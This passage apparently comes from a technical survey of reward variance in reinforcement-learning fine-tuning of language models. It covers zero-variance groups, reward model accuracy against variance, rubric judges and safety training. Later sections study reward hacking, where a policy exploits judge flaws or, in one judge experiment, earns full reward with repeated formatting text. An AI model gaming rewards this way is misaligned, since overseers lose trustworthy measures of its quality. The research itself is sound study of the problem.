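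| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards at least one success among several attempts | Large penalties for failure led to repetitive text, and stabilizing the training did not produce success |

The two step-based methods ran about five times as long as the others, in case they needed more time. All four algorithms learned an easier version with three branches of three nodes, which the starting model solved about 20 percent of the time, so the failures came from the lack of initial success rather than from broken code.

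The model did learn the hard task when half its training examples were easier graphs with five branches of five nodes, but two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average reward leveled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

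The right difficulty is hard to know in advance, so Prakash and Buvanesh also mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts. The model learned every kind, and its reward reached 1.0. Developers can therefore include a range of difficulties instead of guessing which one will transfer.

The new variance on hard examples can come from training on easy ones alone. A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten graphs. At that success rate, reward variance on the hard task is 0.23, close to the maximum. A model trained on both kinds solved about 85 percent.

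The study used one small model and one artificial task. Math and programming problems may not have easier versions that teach the same skills so neatly. The model must also solve some of the easier tasks for the approach to work.

### Using groups with equal rewards

Some methods keep the zero-variance groups and add another source of information. Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, uses the entropy H_t of the policy's choice at each token, and sets the token's advantage to

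$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if all answers are correct}\\[2pt]-\alpha\,(H_{\max}-H_t) & \text{if all answers are wrong}\end{cases}$$

where α is a constant and H_max is the highest entropy in the answer. Correct groups reinforce uncertain choices most, since these often mark turning points in the reasoning. Wrong groups penalize uncertain choices least, so that the model can revisit them. With the same number of answers and updates as GRPO, RL-ZVP reached an average accuracy of 33.9 percent on the smaller model and 55.1 percent on the larger one, gains of 2.8 and 5.2 points.

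The entropy H_t measures how open a token choice was, not whether the model chose well, because it depends only on the text before the token. If a policy solves a prompt every time, the pushes toward different tokens therefore average out to zero, apart from effects of answer length, and each update is random, much like genetic drift. A group's correctness is informative only when the policy could have produced a different result. For example, a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets all eight answers in a group right 43 percent of the time, and reinforcing those answers favors success over the failures that were not sampled.

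Groups with only wrong answers are riskier because penalizing those answers can also penalize correct steps. When Yu and colleagues had a language model judge the steps in a GRPO-trained model's solutions, it judged 51.5 percent of the steps in wrong solutions to be correct. In a mixed group, correct answers that share those steps offset the penalty, but an all-wrong group has no such answers. They also found that replacing the most uncertain 5 percent of tokens hurt accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the most certain 5 percent. This makes entropy a reasonable guide to which tokens affect accuracy, though it doesn't indicate whether those tokens are correct.

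*Beyond Entropy* (2026) tested this more directly by training only on groups with zero advantage. It replaced entropy with a score designed to track whether each token is correct, and outperformed RL-ZVP by an average of 3.2 percent. But adding a teacher's solutions does not always beat using entropy. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 47.5 percent on language tasks with RL-ZVP and 47.1 percent with ReLIFT, which fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. ReLIFT did slightly better on image tasks.

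COPO, the method of Han and colleagues, compares prompts with each other by giving all the answers to a prompt the same advantage, based on how far the prompt's average reward lies from the batch average. If the batch averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, every answer to a prompt that always fails gets −2. Every answer to a prompt that averages 0.5 gets +0.5, including the half that are wrong. To reward fewer wrong answers, COPO relies mostly on the usual comparison among answers to the same prompt when the final answers differ, and on the comparison between prompts when they agree. When all the answers to a prompt are wrong, COPO uses only the comparison between prompts.

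Differences between prompts mostly reflect difficulty, so on a prompt the model never solves, the updates from COPO's comparison between prompts cancel out on average. On other prompts, the expected update is in the right direction but, before rescaling, has only 1/G of the usual strength, because each answer's reward makes up only 1/G of the prompt's average.

The results are therefore surprising. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 55.8 percent with GRPO and 60.4 percent with COPO. Using only the comparison between prompts gave almost the same result as COPO, and using that comparison only for all-wrong groups gave 58.9 percent. But the runs lasted only about 60 steps, Han and colleagues reported COPO's best results, and the same model did slightly worse with COPO than with GRPO on AIME 2024. Some of the gain may come from steadier training, since GRPO's accuracy fell late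 in the 7-billion-parameter run.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*SCOPE-RL* creates real differences in reward by checking more of each answer. Before training, a teacher model splits each problem into sub-questions with known answers. If fewer than half of the policy's eight answers to the original problem are correct, the policy tries again and sees the sub-questions but not their answers.

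Half the reward depends on how many sub-questions the policy answers correctly before its first mistake, and the other half is given only if every answer is correct, including the final one. With four sub-questions, an attempt that first goes wrong at the third gets 0.25, while one that goes wrong at the first gets 0. Attempts that get further now earn more, even in a group with no correct final answer. But the reward can also be misleading, because a policy that solves the problem by another route but gets the first sub-question wrong earns nothing.

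A second training stage gives different rewards to different correct answers. A language model labels each reasoning step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls with the shares of the other types and with the total number of steps. A wrong final answer always gets zero. Groups in which every answer is correct then have some reward variance, but it depends on the model's labels, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in labeling into full-sized updates.

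Starting from Qwen3-8B-Instruct, GRPO reached an average of 55.8 percent on four benchmarks. The first stage raised this to 65.9 percent and the second to 66.4 percent. With a different training set, the figures were 53.6, 62.4 and 64.8 percent. The second stage mainly shortened answers. Giving sub-questions for every problem, rather than selectively, reached only 58.5 percent with the first training set, probably because the policy got too little practice on problems in their original form.

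*SCOPE-RL* compares its method with GRPO at the same number of updates, but its method also gets sub-questions from a teacher and extra attempts at hard problems. The gains therefore support adding information about the solution, but they don't show that the method makes better use of the original rewards.

### Rewarding variety

Training can also reward answers for differing from one another. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang et al., 2025) applies this to problems without known answers. An earlier method, TTRL, takes the most common final answer in a group as correct and rewards agreement with it. Once all the answers agree, reward variance is zero even if the answers are wrong, and further training is unlikely to correct the mistake.

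Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, combines the majority vote with a novelty score. Another model represents the meaning of each answer's reasoning as a list of numbers, and the novelty score is higher when the reasoning is less similar to that of the other answers. Answers that agree with the majority get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and valid answers that disagree get between −1 and −0.5. More novel reasoning earns a higher reward within each range, but it can't raise an answer that disagrees with the majority above one that agrees.

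Zhou and colleagues compare their method to evolutionary computation, with the vote as selection and novelty as variation. The analogy is inexact because a novelty reward, unlike mutation, only favors unusual answers that the policy has already produced. It is closer to negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better when it is rare.

A theorem in the paper explains the benefit in a simplified case where correctness is known. If several kinds of solution are correct, the average reward is the same whether the policy uses one kind or all of them. A small enough bonus for dissimilarity spreads the probability across all the correct kinds without giving any to incorrect solutions.

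The table shows AIME 2025 results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training without labels on one of two problem sets. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent. The untrained model scored 5.5 and 30.0.

| Method | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1 / 34.8 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
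| EVOL-RL without its entropy bonus | 14.7 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| EVOL-RL without looser clipping | 11.4 / 31.3 | 8.1 / 31.1 |

The looser clipping, taken from *DAPO*, lets rare but successful choices gain probability faster. Novelty helped in both cases, but on the small AIME 2024 set the entropy bonus and looser clipping mattered much more. The full method's lead over TTRL therefore doesn't measure novelty's contribution.

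Rewarding novelty is risky when all responses in a group give the same answer. EVOL-RL rescales the novelty scores to fill the whole range, so even near-identical responses get clearly different rewards, and these differences alone determine the update. If the shared answer is wrong, the policy learns more varied ways to reach it.

### Which prompts account for the gains?

The best evidence concerns prompts on which every attempt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh raised a model's success rate from zero to about 85 percent by changing only the training examples, and *SCOPE-RL* gained 9 to 10 points by breaking hard problems into parts. Both gave the policy tasks on which some attempts could receive more reward than others. Dynamic sampling and GRESO can only redirect effort to prompts where rewards already differ between attempts. RL-ZVP and COPO have shown smaller gains, and the reasons for them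 are less clear.

The evidence on solved prompts is mixed. *SCOPE-RL*'s second stage, which compares correct answers with each other, added only 0.5 and 2.4 points of accuracy. *EchoRL* argues that all-correct groups still contain useful signals. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a bonus for novelty among correct answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2, far more than restarting failed attempts did. Combining the bonus with restarts raised accuracy by 4.9 points and pass@16 by 6.8.

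The novelty bonus also applied to correct answers in mixed groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from solved prompts. But it does suggest that if the policy settles on one way of solving easy problems, it may lose another that a harder problem requires. This loss can't be detected from the success rate on solved prompts.

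## What makes a reward model or preference dataset give useful variance?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that accuracy misses something training needs. If r is the reward model's score and r* the true reward, accuracy on a prompt is

$$\mathrm{acc}=\Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(y'))=\operatorname{sign}(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\big]$$

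for pairs of answers y and y′ from some chosen distribution. Only the sign of each difference counts. Reward variance depends on the size of the differences, and on how likely the policy is to give those answers.

Take the three answers to the sum problem again, and suppose two reward models score them.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a mistake | 0.7 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.2 |
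| Bare total | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0 |
| Sound working | 0.1 | 1 | 0.502 | 1 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00000044. Model B prefers the faulty answer to the bare total, so its accuracy is 67 percent, and its reward variance is 0.070. Under the natural gradient, probabilities follow the replicator equation with the reward model's score as fitness, so the average true reward rises at the rate

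$$\frac{dJ^*}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,r)=\rho\,\sigma^*\sigma$$

where σ* and σ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score, and ρ is the correlation between them. The rate is 0.00022 with model A and 0.052 with model B, about 240 times as fast, although B is less accurate. Breeders face the same situation when they select for one trait in order to improve another that is harder to measure.

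Model A's only problem here is the scale of its scores, which normalization would correct. Multiplying the scores by 500 would reproduce the true reward, apart from a constant.

### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues prove a minimum training time for any policy that writes one token at a time. Let t be the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by Δ, and let v̄ be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Then

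$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\Delta/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\bar v^{1/3}}$$

L is the maximum answer length, λ is the KL coefficient, and γ is the largest value during that time of the Jacobian factor from the earlier gradient bounds. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long.

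The 2023 theorem showed only that the gradient is small when the reward variance is small. A small gradient could still grow quickly after a few steps. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too. But the constants are very loose. For answers of up to 512 tokens, 8L² is about two million, so the theorem establishes the direction of the effect but can't usefully predict its size.

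Two further theorems assume that each answer has its own logit. One shows that for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer much higher than the rest and ranks every pair of the other answers backward. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2 percent. It needs time at most proportional to 1/π, where π is the starting probability of the excellent answer, so this bound is small only if the policy already writes that answer occasionally.

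This does not make accuracy harmful. The full theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracies, so at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem proves that such models exist, but does not show how often developers end up with one.

The remaining theorem shows that no reward model is best for every policy. Suppose one reward model gives 1 to an answer that pairs off the numbers and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for an answer that uses the formula n(n+1)/2. A policy that often pairs numbers but almost never uses the formula learns quickly from the pairing model and slowly from the formula model. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. If a policy uses the formula with probability at most 1/T², its reward variance under the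 formula model is at most 8/T², and training time grows at least in proportion to T.

### Testing accuracy against variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on example answers and then trained it with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward because human ratings would have been expensive. They trained five of the reward models on preference pairs ArmoRM had labeled, and varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy (on-policy pairs). The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models (off-policy pairs).

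A sixth reward model was designed to be perfectly accurate but low in variance. It used ArmoRM's scores, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. For comparison, the experiment also included training directly on the true reward.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
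| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each reward was first normalized to have a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts, so the variances in the table are shares of a total of 1. About 63 percent of the variance in the first model's scores is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and a per-prompt baseline removes it. For the true reward, only about a quarter of the variance is between answers to the same prompt.

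The training algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which uses the average reward of the other sampled answers as each answer's baseline. Each prompt had two sampled answers here, so each answer's advantage was its reward minus the other's. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so small differences in reward give small updates.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. On-policy accuracy correlated at −0.28 with the true gain, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated best with it, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance performed much worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on some proxy rewards even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

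That lead did not last with longer training on a proxy. The true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

The way the sixth model was made limits what we can conclude from its failure. Its variance averages 0.111 and is almost zero on half the prompts, so it must average about 0.22 on the other half, close to the true reward's 0.256. Training on it was therefore much like training on the true reward with half the prompts missing. Changing the fraction of prompts or the shrinkage factor didn't alter the trends much, but a naturally trained reward model with high accuracy and low variance would be stronger evidence. Because the comparison has only six reward models, including this one also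 helps make the correlations for accuracy negative, as the paper acknowledges.

The correlation of 0.83 was also the highest of five. The appendix repeats the experiment with Pythia-1B in four variations.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
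| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Reward variance is a good predictor of how fast the proxy reward rises, as the mathematics suggests, but alone it is a weak predictor for the true reward. This is because, in the formula ρσ*σ, a larger σ makes the true reward rise faster only to the extent that the proxy reward correlates with it.

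### Does the best reward model depend on the policy?

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Training a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with it raised RM-Gemma-2B's own score by 0.90 but the true reward by only 0.27. Training the same policy with RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised that model's score less, by 0.74, and the true reward more, by 0.32.

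With policies of about 1 billion parameters, the best reward model varied by policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was best for Pythia-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for the fine-tuned Llama and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the instruction-tuned Llama. Some margins were tiny (0.176 against 0.173 for Pythia-1B). GRM-Gemma-2-2B also had the lowest variance of the four on Pythia-1B, which is hard to explain if variance is the main factor. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the highest average gain for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, although not always by more than the variation between runs.

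Benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy are more useful for best-of-N sampling than for RL fine-tuning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores predicted best-of-N results well, but that RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. This fits the idea that a reward model has to suit its policy, though shared lineage could help for reasons unrelated to variance.

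### Preference pairs from the current policy

Replacing all the off-policy pairs with on-policy ones doubled the reward variance in the Pythia-2.8B experiment, from 0.314 to 0.630. The likely reason is the way reward models learn. The usual Bradley–Terry model takes the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ to be

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences more probable, which widens the score gap between the preferred answer and the other one. When the pairs come from the policy, the gap widens between answers the policy gives. Pairs from other models may train the reward model to separate answers the policy would hardly ever write.

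On-policy accuracy also rose, from 0.587 to 0.660, while off-policy accuracy fell from 0.762 to 0.630. That drop matters little at the start of training, when the reward model scores only the policy's own answers, but it could matter later, as the policy moves away from the answers in the dataset. A mixture with 75 percent on-policy pairs avoided most of the drop, with an off-policy accuracy of 0.732 and a variance of 0.616.

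On-policy pairs did not always raise the variance much. When Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on preferred UltraFeedback answers, the variance was 0.746 with no on-policy pairs and 0.755 with only on-policy pairs, though on-policy accuracy rose from 0.567 to 0.702. They suggest that the variance changed little because fine-tuning had already made the policy's answers resemble those in the dataset. Sampling pairs from the policy is therefore most likely to add variance when the existing dataset differs from the policy's own answers.

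The choice of pairs probably also affects the size of the reward gaps a model learns, though this is an inference from the Bradley–Terry formula and not a measured result. The formula gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, if 90 percent of people prefer one answer, and about 0.2 if 55 percent do. A dataset full of near-ties would therefore train a reward model to produce small gaps even if every annotator labeled honestly. Pairs with a clear winner would train it to produce larger gaps, but a reward model trained only on those pairs might fail on close comparisons.

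Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the theory to DPO.

### When does stretching rewards add information?

If low variance slows training, an obvious remedy is to stretch the rewards. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, do this for each group of answers. They look for the adjusted rewards z_i that maximize

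$$\sum_i p_i z_i^2$$

where p_i is the probability of answer i under the starting policy, rescaled so that the group sums to 1. The adjusted rewards must have the same weighted average as the originals, stay within fixed limits and never reverse the order of two answers, although they may make them equal. The solution always has at most three levels. The best answers get the maximum reward, the worst get the minimum, and any in between share a single value. A fast search finds the cutoffs, and GRPO then computes advantages from the adjusted rewards.

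Suppose four equally weighted answers have rewards between 0 and 1.

| Original reward | Adjusted reward | Original GRPO advantage | Adjusted GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | +1.39 | +0.99 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.28 | +0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.21 |

The adjustment raises the variance of the rewards from 0.033 to 0.208, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average squared advantage is 1 in both cases. The adjustment instead changes each response's share of the update. The small gap between 0.6 and 0.5 becomes the largest, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 disappears. The adjusted rewards contain less information than the originals because the original scores can't be recovered from them.

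Yang and colleagues prove that their adjustment increases reward variance over all the answers the policy could give. The guaranteed increase is tiny because the adjustment changes only the rewards of sampled answers, and any one long answer has almost no probability.

The weights p_i also become very uneven for long answers. If two 300-token answers differ by 0.1 in their average log-probability per token, one is about 10 trillion times as probable as the other. As the formula is written, a single answer would then carry almost all the weight and keep its original reward. The rewards of higher-scoring answers would be raised to the maximum, and those of lower-scoring answers would be cut to the minimum.

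Even so, the method worked when Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with two public reward models, using eight answers per prompt and repeating each run four times. After the same number of steps, the true reward, again from ArmoRM, was clearly higher with adjusted rewards than with standard GRPO. Larger reward variance can't be the direct cause, because GRPO divides it out. More plausibly, the three levels reduce the influence of outliers and give middling answers a larger part in the update. Comparing the method with other ways of reshaping the scores, such as simple ranks, would test this.

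Whether stretching the rewards helps therefore depends on what it changes. Multiplying every reward by the same constant only changes the scale, as when a wheat breeder switches from centimeters to millimeters and multiplies the variance in height by 100 without getting a taller crop. In the plain policy gradient, this acts like a higher learning rate, enlarges the sampling noise, and weakens any KL penalty by comparison. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it did not change the trends in their results. Under GRPO, it has no effect on the advantages, a property that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses in its analysis.

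Using a different multiplier for each prompt changes which prompts influence training most. GRPO does this when it divides by σ, the spread of the proxy score on each prompt. This would probably have let the perfectly accurate reward model succeed in the Pythia experiment, because it would restore the reward differences on the half of the prompts where they had been shrunk. In the idealized natural-gradient case, dividing by σ makes the true reward rise at a rate of ρσ*, which doesn't depend on the spread of the proxy score. The paper's GRPO runs used only the public reward models, so this prediction is untested, but the results for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B fit it. Across the four reward models, training raised the proxy score by 0.51 to 1.03 but the true reward by only 0.27 to 0.29.

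None of these changes can show which of two equally scored answers is better. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding made-up failures to a group in which every answer is correct. With eight correct answers, adding one made-up failure gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. The paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance. New information has to come from another measurement, such as fresh preference labels or a more detailed check of the answers.

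### Rubrics and graded scores

A rubric is a more detailed check that lists weighted criteria, and a judge model decides which of them an answer meets. Two answers that both fail a pass-or-fail test can then get different scores. In *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, rubric scores gave some reward variance to 32 to 42 percent of the groups whose answers had all received the same outcome reward. The share was 54 to 61 percent for groups in which every answer was wrong, but only 18 to 31 percent for groups in which every answer was correct, probably because most of the criteria came from comparing successes with failures.

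A rubric criterion stops being useful once every answer meets it. *RuACT* (2026) has a model split such a criterion into narrower ones without seeing the policy's answers. *RuACT* then keeps up to three that some current answers pass and others fail. These share the original criterion's weight, so splitting a criterion alone can't give the policy extra reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy for a similar reason. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) instead adapts the prompts until rubric scores differ.

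Combining criteria can also hide differences between answers. If one answer meets only the first of two equally weighted criteria and another meets only the second, both score 0.5. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared an overall rubric score with separate scores for five categories, such as accuracy and completeness, and found that the overall score had the lowest variance within groups, at 0.10. Part of that drop is harmless, because averaging five unrelated scores of equal variance cuts the variance to a fifth. GRPO would undo a uniform reduction when it rescales rewards, but rescaling can't recover differences that have canceled out.

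*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses item response theory to change how the criteria count toward the total. This statistical method from educational testing accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. Compared with adding up rubric points, the method increased the within-prompt share of reward variance by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. It had a smaller effect on exact ties. With groups of eight, tied pairs fell from 5.8 to 3.6 percent on medical questions and from 20.6 to 19.1 percent on science questions.

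In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measured parallel to the accuracy results of Razin and colleagues. They built judges by training a small classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3 models, then used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with GRPO. Agreement in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how well the judge matched GPT-4o's decisions on fixed answers. GPT-4o also graded the final policies.

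| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Reward standard deviation within groups | Final policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B classifier | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B classifier | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The more accurate 8B classifier trained the worst policy of the three, and its scores barely differed within a group. The judge with the most varied scores was the least accurate, and its policy ranked second. We would expect this pattern if both accuracy and variance matter.

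The comparison is weaker evidence that low variance came first. Xie and colleagues used one run per judge and measured the standard deviations on only eight groups per judge, late in training. By then the 8B classifier gave its policy an average reward of 1.000, although GPT-4o scored that policy at 0.506. At least one response contained repeated formatting text and got zero from GPT-4o. The policy may have learned to get high rewards from the classifier without answering well, and the variance may have vanished as a result. Measurements from the first steps of training would help separate the two explanations.

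More varied rubric scores are useful only if they reflect real differences between answers. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore separates stable differences from noise in the judge's decisions.

### Prompts that a model always refuses or always answers

Safety training often gives a reward of 1 for a safe response to a harmful request and 0 for an unsafe one. Harmful requests that the model always refuses or always answers therefore produce zero-variance groups, and *CHASE* (2026) describes both cases. Only the second case needs further correction, since training is meant to stop the model from answering these requests.

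Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that half of the eight-answer groups in their initial GRPO runs were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers also became more varied during training. They attribute this to an entropy bonus, which spreads probability over more answers even when rewards are equal and all the answers within reach are unsafe.

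Their remedy includes supervised training on safe reference answers, a kind of response the model would not have found by sampling. On Qwen3-8B, the average safety error (which combines harmful responses with refusals of harmless requests) was 15.5 percent with GRPO and 1.9 percent with the full method. Three methods that only rework the advantages had errors between 16.1 and 16.5 percent. This is good evidence that the model needs outside information when every response in a group is unsafe. But most of the gain may come from the reference answers alone, because supervised training on similar data, without reinforcement learning, reached 4.5 percent.

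The component tests are less clear. Adding reference answers to a version that already favored answers with large advantages raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24 to 50 percent. But a version without reference answers also reached 50 percent when it had the method's other two components, both designed to protect helpfulness. That version's safety error was 4.7 percent, so the reference answers still affected the final result.

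They also made the model refuse more harmless requests, 14.4 percent compared with 10.2 percent. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 1.2 percent by rewarding usefulness on harmless prompts and applying a KL penalty only on those prompts. A lack of reward variance may pose a further risk, which they did not measure. If a model comes to refuse a harmless request every time, all its answers to that request may earn the same low helpfulness reward, and reinforcement learning can no longer correct the habit.

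Prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe are more likely to get a mix of refusals and answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains on harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts together, with one reward for safety and another for completing the task. In its experiments, separate rewards gave a better balance between safety and refusals than a single preference score. Ambiguous prompts probably also supply more reward variance than clearly harmful ones, though this is an inference from the mixed-group formula.

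Graded safety scores are another source of variance. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a commercial judge that gives the probability that a response is harmful. In one condition, the reward was 1 minus that probability. In another, it was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so responses with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 earned the same reward. They used a second judge to identify harmful responses that the first had confidently passed as safe. These responses became less common in all 11 runs that used the first judge's probabilities without a cutoff, but more common in both runs with the cutoff. The cutoff was tested only on Llama-3.1-8B.

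The graded reward also worked well overall when Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score on harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against the Llama model fell from 28.7 percent to at most 3.3 percent. They did not report reward variance within groups, so the link to variance is again an inference. Once every response passes a cutoff, the cutoff scores them all the same, while a graded score still rewards the policy for moving from doubtful responses to clearly safe ones.

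## Can reward variance push a model the wrong way?

A proxy reward can vary widely between answers without tracking their quality. Whether training on the proxy improves true quality depends on the covariance between the proxy and the true reward, and this covariance can be negative.

Let r be the proxy reward and r* the true reward. A KL-penalized step turns the current policy π into a new policy q by multiplying each answer's probability by w = e^{βr}/Z. These multipliers average 1 under π, so the change in average true reward is

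$$\mathbb{E}_q[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\,r^*]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(w,r^*)$$

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, state this identity for a step of any size. It is the Price equation with true reward as the trait. For small β, w is approximately 1 + β(r − r̄), so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\approx\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r,r^*)$$

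As shown earlier, the proxy reward gains about β Var(r), so it rises whenever it varies. Its covariance with the true reward can range from −σσ* to σσ*, so a larger proxy variance allows the true reward to rise or fall faster.

Suppose a reward model scores the three answers to the sum problem and likes to see working.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Probability before | Probability after (β = 0.5) |
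|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a mistake | 0 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.741 |
| Bare total | 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| Sound working | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.117 |

The proxy's variance is 0.112, almost the same as the true reward's 0.11, but the covariance between them is −0.032. After one step, the average proxy reward rises from 0.66 to 0.71 and the average true reward falls from 0.200 to 0.188. The best answer has the highest score and becomes more common, but the average true reward still falls because the correct bare total loses more than the best answer gains.

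### Reward hacking as selection on a proxy

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. It often appears only after a period of real improvement, and the covariance between reward and true quality explains why. Suppose 79 percent of a policy's answers fail and score 0, 20 percent are good and score 1, and 1 percent are worthless but score 2 by exploiting a flaw in the judge. At first the covariance is positive (0.156), because good answers score far above the average of 0.22.

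As β increases, the share of good answers rises from 20 percent to a peak of 53 percent at β ≈ 2.2. At the peak, the average score is exactly 1, the same as the score of a good answer, so the covariance is zero. As β increases further, exploits displace good answers. At β = 5, 88 percent of answers are exploits and 12 percent are good, fewer than at the start, even though the average proxy score has risen throughout.

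Checking the judge on the starting policy's answers would probably miss this flaw. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies how to choose answers for experts to label before training. In its simplified model, a judge overrates several kinds of rare bad output, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the output it covers. If there are 100 kinds of bad output that together make up 1 percent of answers, the paper's theorems imply that even 7,000 labels on the starting policy's answers would very probably leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. About 1,500 are enough if the answers come from a distribution close to what a policy trained on the judge would write, with extra weight on that policy's rarer outputs.

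Dandapanthula and colleagues report that this method reduced reward hacking in clinical note writing and in a test of sycophancy, whereas labels on the starting model's answers did not.

### Noise and heritability

A judge may also give the same answer different scores on different occasions. Write the reward as r = t + e, where t is the average score the judge would give that answer over many attempts and e is the luck of one attempt. If the luck is unrelated to the answer, then

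$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r,r^*)=\mathrm{Cov}(t,r^*)$$
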